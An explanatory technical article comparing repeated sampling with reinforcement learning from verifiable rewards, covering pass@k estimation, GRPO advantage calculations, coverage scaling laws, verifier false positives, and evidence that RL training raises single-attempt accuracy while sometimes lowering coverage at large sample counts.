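# Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: coverage, single-attempt accuracy and diversity

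## What do repeated sampling and training with verifiable rewards each do, and how are they scored?

Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two ways to get more correct answers from a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. In repeated sampling, the user draws many independent answers to one problem from an unchanged model and keeps one that passes the check. In RLVR, a trainer has the model answer thousands of problems, checks every answer, and adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the ones that passed more probable. Most of the research concerns mathematics, programming and formal proof, where answers are easy to check automatically. A user can also combine the two by sampling many times from a model trained with RLVR, though the training may change how much the extra samples help.

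Both methods depend on the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same problem. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any problem the model defines a distribution over all the answers it could write. The probabilities of the correct answers add up to the problem's success probability, p. If p is 0.02, the model gets the problem right about once in fifty tries.

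The value of p depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model and the problem. Temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution each token is drawn from, has a large effect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that a 679-million-parameter version did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. Token limits also matter, because an answer cut off before its conclusion normally counts as wrong.

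A verifier is the program that decides whether an answer is correct. It is usually an answer key for mathematics, a set of unit tests for code, and a proof checker such as Lean for formal proofs. An answer key is the weakest of these because it checks only the final result, so a lucky guess passes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) manually checked the reasoning for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one answer with sound reasoning. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, five out of six did, with one ambiguous case set aside. Lucky guesses therefore account for only a few of the solved problems in those samples.

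### Drawing many answers

The procedure has two steps, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, describe it: generate many candidate solutions at a temperature above zero, then use a verifier to pick one. The chance that the first step yields at least one correct answer follows directly from p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

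pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the problem with p = 0.02, that is 2% at one attempt, 18% at ten and about 87% at a hundred.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its individual problems. Averaging the success probabilities first and then applying the formula would generally give a different result. Chen and colleagues show three example problems that the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Applying the formula to each gives the following values:

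| Success probability | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | ~100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three results | 36% | 63% | 80% |
| Formula applied to the average p | 36% | 99% | ~100% |

The last row shows the mistake of averaging the success probabilities first. This makes the set look almost solved at ten attempts, even though the easy problem has no room left to improve and the hard one has barely improved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a benchmark's curve depends on the full distribution of success probabilities across its problems, and at large k especially on how many of them are close to zero.

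Pass@k at a large k is called coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves within a stated sampling budget. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer "average success rate" because "coverage" suggests that each problem either is or is not solvable, whereas a problem that each sample has a 0.005 probability of solving will be solved in some batches of 100 samples and not in others.

Nobody observes p directly, so evaluators have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k answers per problem and counting the problems with a success works, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew more than they needed (n = 200 per problem, for k up to 100), counted the c correct answers, and computed how often a random selection of k from those n would contain a success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) of those selections contain only wrong answers.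 The estimate for the problem is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If one of four answers is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs include the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate, 0.25, into the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 44% instead. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because the formula's curve flattens as p rises, so an observed rate below the true one lowers the estimate more than an equal error upward raises it. The counting formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true pass@k.

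The estimate can still be noisy. When k equals n, the number of samples, the formula returns only 0 or 1 for each problem, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that model rankings become unstable as k approaches n. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case error and settles on drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest k reported. If a problem's success probability is well below 1/n, its samples will usually include no correct answer, and no formula can then distinguish it from an impossible problem.

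Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that already knows the unit tests and picks the best of k samples. A user without the tests has to choose a sample some other way, so a high pass@k does not guarantee that the user ends up with a correct answer. The difference can be large. On HumanEval, their set of 164 programming problems, a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose among them, and 44.5% when the chosen sample was the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model.

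### Training on checked answers

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for fine-tuning open models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly took its reward from a second neural network that predicted which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* put a verification function in that network's place: a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct, nothing otherwise. The model as it stood before such a run is the base model, whether it had only gone through pretraining on raw text or had already received some fine-tuning. (In *Tulu 3* it had received a lot.)

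*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. Much of the later work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with that network and compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. One round goes like this:

1. The trainer picks a batch of problems, and the current model writes a group of complete answers to each. Each of these answers is a rollout.
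2. The verifier marks every rollout, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. The trainer computes an advantage for each rollout, a number that expresses how much better or worse it did than its group.
4. The optimizer changes the weights so as to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantage.
5. The updated model writes the rollouts for the next batch.

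*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, defines a rollout's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and two of a group's eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation for c correct rollouts out of G is √(c(G − c))/G, which here is √12/8, or 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a false step in an answer that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the correct steps.

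Implementations differ in small ways that change these numbers. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root would give +1.62 and −0.54. Programs also add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The Dr. GRPO variant does not divide by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25.

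Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single correct rollout among eight gets +2.65, while each correct rollout in an even split gets +1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the GRPO update for the whole problem, before the usual safeguards, equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average gradient of the correct rollouts and that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for two correct out of eight, and 0.331 for one out of eight. It is zero when all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, so an all-failed group gives no signal. The safeguards are a clipping rule, which limits how far one round of updates can shift the probabilities, and an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

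*DeepSeekMath* itself scored its rollouts with a learned reward model. The best-known case of GRPO with a rule-based check is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained directly from a pretrained model without fine-tuning it first. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 towards the end. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and accuracy with a majority vote over several samples reached 86.7%.

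RLVR needs a verifier only during training. Afterwards, the model can answer a new problem in one attempt without an answer key, since any improvement from training is already in its weights. Repeated sampling needs a verifier, or a substitute such as the majority vote, every time someone uses the model.

### Accuracy, coverage and variety

Discussions of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often conflate three quantities: how often a single answer is correct, how many problems the model solves at least once in many attempts, and how many different correct solutions it produces.

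Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the average of p over the problems, and a model with higher pass@1 can have lower coverage. For example, one model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second is ahead at one attempt, 60% to 50%, but at ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second is still at 60%. Yue and colleagues report that the curves of base models and their RLVR-trained versions can cross in this way. Which of the two example models is better depends on how many attempts the user can check. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead reports the share of problems on which p reaches some threshold, and shows that pass@k is a weighted average of such shares that gives more weight to low thresholds. At k = 100, about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 3%, so coverage mostly measures whether the model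 can ever get a problem right and carries little information about reliability.

The usual training objective contains only the first of these quantities. Maximizing expected reward means maximizing the average p on the training problems, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the gradient of standard reinforcement learning is the gradient of pass@1. How the probability is divided among different correct answers does not affect the objective. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that a model that always writes the same correct solution and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions both attain the maximum. In the group of eight above, the two correct rollouts each get +1.73 whether their solutions are the same or different.

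Pass@k also doesn't measure diversity, though people often treat it as if it did. It depends only on p, so two models with equal p have equal pass@k at every k, even if one is much more repetitive. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems in two ways, with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own shortest correct answer. Completions could be up to 1,024 tokens long. On 100 held-out problems, the two versions scored about the same with 32 samples (96.9% and 97.2%), while GRPO led with one sample (63.4% to 57.1%). Yet GRPO's correct solutions were about 15% less varied, measured by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. The model is small and the problems are easy, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings, but pass@k will still not measure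 diversity there, because this limitation follows from its formula.

The number of different correct answers in a batch is an unreliable measure of diversity because it also rises when the model simply becomes more accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the chance that two correct answers differ. This equals one minus the sum of the squared shares of correct answers that go to each solution. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and divides its successes evenly among four solutions. Eight samples yield 0.73 different correct solutions on average, and two correct answers differ 75% of the time. If training then makes the model right 90% of the time, with nine in ten successes using one solution and the rest using a second, the average count for eight samples more than doubles to 1.53, while the chance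 that two correct answers differ drops to 18%.

Measuring diversity also requires deciding when two solutions count as different. Comparing word sequences captures differences in phrasing, but a model can phrase one method in many ways. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) groups correct mathematical solutions by approach and finds that training for varied wording does not necessarily widen the range of approaches. d'Aliberti and colleagues use tasks in which a program can check whether a solution is correct and whether two solutions are the same, such as coloring a graph so that no two neighbors match. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 of these coloring problems eight times each and was correct in all 1,024 attempts, so its accuracy and coverage were both 100%. However, the eight attempts at each problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average, and 95.1% of the pairs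 of correct answers to the same problem were repeats.

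## How fast does coverage grow with more samples, and when does it yield a usable answer?

Coverage usually keeps growing for as long as researchers keep sampling, but each gain takes many more samples than the one before. Systematic measurements began in 2024 with Brown and colleagues, who used five benchmarks. Two were sets of 128 word problems each, one from GSM8K and one from the harder MATH. The others were 130 mathematics problems stated in the proof language Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), the competitive programming problems of CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, where models fix reported faults in real software. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, two open models from Meta, each answered every problem in the first four benchmarks 10,000 times. SWE-bench Lite needs longer inputs than those models accept, so Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which attempted each issue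 250 times. They then tested other models, some very small, on MATH and CodeContests.

| Model and benchmark | Coverage with 1 sample | Coverage at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

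With repeated attempts, the Llama and DeepSeek models solved more problems on all five benchmarks than GPT-4o did in one attempt, although GPT-4o was stronger than any of them when each had only one. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also beat the best single-attempt score at the time, 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost $51.

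The Pythia-160M result calls for some caution, since a model that small will presumably guess some MATH answers correctly by luck in 10,000 tries.

### The shape of the curve

Brown and colleagues fitted their curves with an exponentiated power law. If c is coverage and k the number of samples, then

c ≈ exp(−A k^(−B)),

where A and B are positive constants that differ between models and benchmarks. When c is close to 1, this is nearly the same as saying that the unsolved share, 1 − c, equals A k^(−B). The formula fits most of the curves well, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH departs from it visibly. Within one model family, the curves have nearly the same shape when the number of samples is on a logarithmic scale, and they differ mainly by a sideways shift. A weaker model thus needs a roughly constant multiple of its stronger relative's samples to reach the same coverage.

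*DecompRL* (2026) interprets this formula in terms of problem difficulty. A problem with success probability p takes about 1/p samples to solve, so log(1/p) is a natural measure of its difficulty. On that scale, the fitted curve is a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities. Difficulties would follow this distribution if each problem posed several separate obstacles and the hardest one determined the problem's difficulty. This interpretation is based on the fitted curve, not on measurements of any obstacles.

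The power law seems odd at first because the failure rate on a single problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. At p = 0.01, it halves every 69 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues tested Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and confirmed that the curve for each problem was exponential, while the average over the same problems followed a power law.

The explanation is that p varies widely across problems. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k and has probably not solved those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with p below 1/k. If many problems have p near zero, that share shrinks slowly as k grows, even though each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially.

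A Beta distribution makes this exact. It describes a quantity between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). When a is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, and a smaller a means more very hard problems. To get the unsolved share after k attempts, one averages (1 − p)^k over this distribution. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the result is a ratio of two known integrals:

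unsolved share = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)] ≈ constant × k^(−a).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large k. The parameter b affects only the constant factor. With a = 0.3, taking ten times as many samples roughly halves the unsolved share, since 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50. The table compares a benchmark with a = 0.3 and b = 1, where p averages 23%, with one where every problem has p = 23%.

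| Samples per problem | Unsolved, Beta-distributed p | Unsolved, same p for every problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 22.5% | ~0% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | ~0% |
| 10,000 | 5.7% | ~0% |

The same contrast appears in real data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyzes Brown and colleagues' samples and reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

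The result holds without assuming a Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that coverage follows a power law with exponent a if the density of p is proportional to p^(a−1) near zero, and, under mild conditions, only if it is. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the "if" part by substituting z = pk in the average of (1 − p)^k. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k becomes e^(−z), and the factor k^(−a) comes out of the integral. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) likewise finds, in an exactly solvable linear model, that the hardest examples alone set the final slope.

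The law fails when a benchmark lacks this tail of hard problems. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if the density of p vanishes fast enough near zero, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k. GSM8K comes close to this. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, examine a Llama-3 run on 127 GSM8K problems. The model solved one problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. After a few dozen samples, the curve for all 127 problems follows the exponential curve of that one problem.

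Where the power law does hold, each halving of the failure rate takes more new samples than the last. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving a failure rate that falls exponentially takes a fixed number of extra samples, while halving one that follows a power law with exponent a means multiplying the number of samples by 2^(1/a). That multiple is 4 for a = 0.5, about 10 for a = 0.3 and 1,024 for a = 0.1.

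The same paper adds that problems with p = 0 cap coverage. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text some probability has no such problems, so unlimited sampling would solve everything. In practice, p can be too small for this to matter. For example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

### Predicting coverage from fewer samples

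Ten thousand samples per problem take a lot of compute, so evaluators often draw a few dozen and extrapolate, usually by fitting a straight line to coverage against k on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also be the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. A fit at small k then captures the first, but the second determines coverage at large k.

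They instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem and compute coverage from it. They also draw more of their samples from the problems that look hardest, since whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or 0.75 hardly affects coverage at large k. With 10,000 samples for a whole benchmark, their forecasts were much closer to the true curve (measured with 10,000 samples per problem) than those of earlier methods.

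Singh and Singh show that any such forecast rests on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. With n samples per problem, the distribution of success counts determines the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, but coverage at a larger k also depends on the averages of higher powers. Adding problems at the same n makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but does not determine the higher ones. They calculated the resulting uncertainty for four of Brown and colleagues' data sets. Even with unlimited problems, 16 samples per problem would leave the unsolved share at k = 1,000 uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst (Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH).

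The uncertainty is often much smaller with 64 samples. But a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate extrapolation. On GSM8K, with its single hard problem, the Beta method underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. A measured pass@1,000 is therefore much stronger evidence than one extrapolated from 16 or 64 samples.

### Finding the correct answer among the samples

Anything a proof checker accepts is a valid proof of the formal statement, so picking out a correct answer is trivial and every gain in coverage is a gain in usable answers. If a verifier never accepts wrong answers but sometimes rejects correct ones, the main effect is that more samples are needed, because the chance of an accepted answer falls from p to some fraction of p. The harm is greater when the verifier rejects nearly all correct answers to a problem. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests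 on solutions the benchmark lists as correct, and some of these solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems. Some tests accepted only one particular output where the problem allowed several. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had flaky tests, which gave different verdicts on the same code. The results were similar with those issues removed.

Word problems have no such checker outside a benchmark, because the user has no answer key. The simplest substitute is a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. Brown and colleagues compared it with two methods that use a reward model, a neural network that scores each solution. One takes the highest-scoring solution (best-of-N), and the other weights the votes by score. The accuracy of all three methods leveled off at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to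 98.4%, but the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Drawing more samples does not help a vote recover a rare correct answer, because it does not change which answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 2% and one wrong answer has 10%. In 50 samples, they appear 1 and 5 times on average, and the correct answer might win by luck. In 10,000 samples, they appear 200 and 1,000 times on average, and the correct answer has essentially no chance of winning. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most probable answer is correct. That share can be well below coverage, and also below the accuracy of a vote over fewer samples.

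Best-of-N does not need the correct answer to be common, but it depends on the reward model's mistakes. A larger pile contains more wrong answers, and hence a better chance that one of them has an undeservedly high score. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that, in the worst case, voting and best-of-N both keep failing at a constant rate however many samples the user draws. Their own method, Best-of-Majority, combines the two:

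1. Draw N answers and group those that are mathematically equivalent.
2. Discard every group whose share of the samples is below a threshold.
3. Among the remaining groups, return the one with the highest average reward.

The threshold is there because the reward model was probably trained on few examples resembling a very rare answer, which makes a high score for one less trustworthy. Di and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, with 500 samples each, best-of-N got 83.6% right and majority voting 86.4%. Best-of-Majority got between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold, so it beat majority voting by at most one point. The difference was clearer on AIME 2024, where best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority held roughly steady.

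Best-of-Majority can select a correct answer that came second or third in the vote, but a very rare one falls below the threshold. At the setting that gave 87.4%, an answer had to appear at least 8 times in 500 samples to pass. The user could lower the threshold, but at zero the method is best-of-N. The theoretical guarantee requires a threshold of three quarters of the correct answer's probability, which the user does not know.

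### What false positives do to a rare answer

Many verifiers accept or reject each answer separately, as unit tests do. The number that matters most is then the false-positive rate f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. A sample is correct with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

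p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p = 0.00001 and f = 0.001, a million samples contain about 10 correct answers and 999,990 wrong ones. The verifier rejects 99.9% of the wrong answers but still accepts about 1,000 of them, so only about 10 of the 1,010 accepted answers, or 1%, are correct. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Success probability p | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 0.001 | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 0.1 |
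|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 0.01% |

For an accepted answer to have even odds of being right, f must be about as small as p. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for mathematics problems used to make training data, where accepting a wrong answer would teach the model something false.

The formula does not include the number of samples. Iyengar proves that if the user submits a random accepted answer, the chance of success is the value above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. In the example with p = 0.00001, coverage is about 10% at 10,000 samples and 63% at 100,000, but the chance of submitting a correct answer is about 1% at both. A user can exceed this limit only with another way to tell the accepted answers apart, such as a score. The limit then becomes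 the accuracy of answers at the very top of the scoring scale, which may be higher or lower than the original limit.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on code. HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming tasks, have fairly few unit tests per task, and extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether a program was correct. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o, and calculated how often a program that passed the original tests was correct. This is the accuracy a user would reach with unlimited samples.

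Programs from weaker models more often passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One faulty solution converted every number to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Even with unlimited sampling, several weak models were less accurate than GPT-4o was with a single attempt. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so the size of the gap reflects these two benchmarks and would be smaller with more thorough tests.

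Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a user should stop sampling. A correct program earned 1 point, returning no program earned 0, and the penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests ranged from 0 to 8 points. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B helps explain this. It assumes that 58% of the tasks are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), and a quarter of all wrong programs pass the tests. By the formula, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. The easy tasks are mostly finished after an attempt or two, so further sampling mainly adds passing programs for hard tasks, and most of those are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for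 a correct one, these extra attempts lose points on average.

"False positive rate" has two meanings in this literature. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. Iyengar measures f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and finds that it rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval+. Stronger models' errors are evidently subtler, but their accepted programs can still be more reliable because the models make fewer errors. For example, a hypothetical model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31 would be right in 97% of accepted cases, compared with 88% for one with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015.

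### Evidence from mathematics

When no answer key is available, developers often ask another language model to judge each solution, and such judges can have a very high false-positive rate, f. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight judges on MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the correct answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. Asking more judges did not help, because they made the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts added 4.8 percentage points to the final accuracy at 64 samples.

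Other verifiers can give better results. *Heimdall* (2025) reports that taking the majority verdict from repeated checks by one verifier model lowered both false-positive and false-negative rates on AIME problems. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines many weak judges and reward models into one score, called Weaver. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the solution with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% with judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge, so a selection method's results on one benchmark are a poor guide to its results on another.

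Even when solutions are graded against an answer key, some that count as correct have flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, manually checked solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models for such cases. They were more common on harder benchmarks, and drawing more samples did not eliminate them. On 90 AIME problems graded by the answer key, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct's coverage was far above its best-of-N accuracy, but the gap was considerably smaller when only sound solutions counted. So on some problems where the reward model seemed to have failed to select a correct solution, none of the samples was sound.

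Brown and colleagues had found valid reasoning more often on the much easier GSM8K, where over 90% of 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed valid steps. Difficulty probably explains some of the difference. Stricter marking may also explain some of it, since Wang and colleagues also counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step.

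## How does training change success at one attempt and at many?

Training with verifiable rewards usually raises single-attempt accuracy, but the base model often catches up as both models get more attempts, and it may end up solving more problems. For example, suppose training changes the success probabilities on two problems from 0.30 and 0.02 to 0.80 and 0.001. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 0.16 to about 0.40, but with 100 independent attempts per problem, the expected share of problems solved falls from about 93% to about 55%.

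| Samples per problem | pass@k, base model | pass@k, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 6 | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |
| 1,000 | ~100% | 82% |

After three attempts, the trained model has almost certainly solved the easier problem. Any further rise in its coverage must come from the harder one, which it needs about 1,000 attempts on average to solve, compared with 50 for the base model. The base model's coverage overtakes the trained model's between six and seven attempts.

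On any single problem, a higher p means a higher pass@k at every k, so the trained model would never fall behind if training never lowered p. A crossing too large to be sampling noise therefore means that training made some problems harder for the model, though not necessarily impossible. With 10,000 samples, the trained model in this example would also solve both problems almost every time.

### Measured crossings

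The broadest set of comparisons comes from Yue and colleagues, who mostly used models that other groups had already trained and released.

| Task | Base models | Source of the trained versions | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRLZoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
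| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

The base models for mathematics had only been pretrained, while those for code and images had already been fine-tuned. All the released models were trained with GRPO or a close variant. Both models in each pair answered the same prompt, without worked examples, at a temperature of 0.6. Answers were limited to 16,384 tokens, or about 32,000 for the DeepCoder pair. The models generated up to 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and up to 128 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva.

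In mathematics, the trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models were up to nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at small k, but the base models eventually overtook them too. Results for code and problems with images followed the same pattern.

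Yue and colleagues also tested Magistral-Medium, a larger model from Mistral. With one attempt per problem, it solved about 7 more AIME 2024 problems and 8 more AIME 2025 problems than its base model, out of 30 in each set. This lead shrank steadily as the number of attempts grew, and little or none of it remained at the highest number tested.

Each curve uses only as many samples per problem as the largest k plotted, so its right-hand end is noisy, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. This makes the exact points where the curves cross uncertain. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to noise because it recurs across several model families and tasks.

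However, a crossing does not always occur within a few hundred samples. In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH with six different algorithms. They sampled eight rollouts per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long. They tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
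|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

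On MATH-500, all six algorithms produced models that slightly outperformed the base model even at 256 samples. On Omni-MATH, three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model. The clearest losses came from training longer with GRPO. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the new Omni-MATH problems rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. Pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16.4 points over the same steps, so most of the later improvement did not carry over to new problems.

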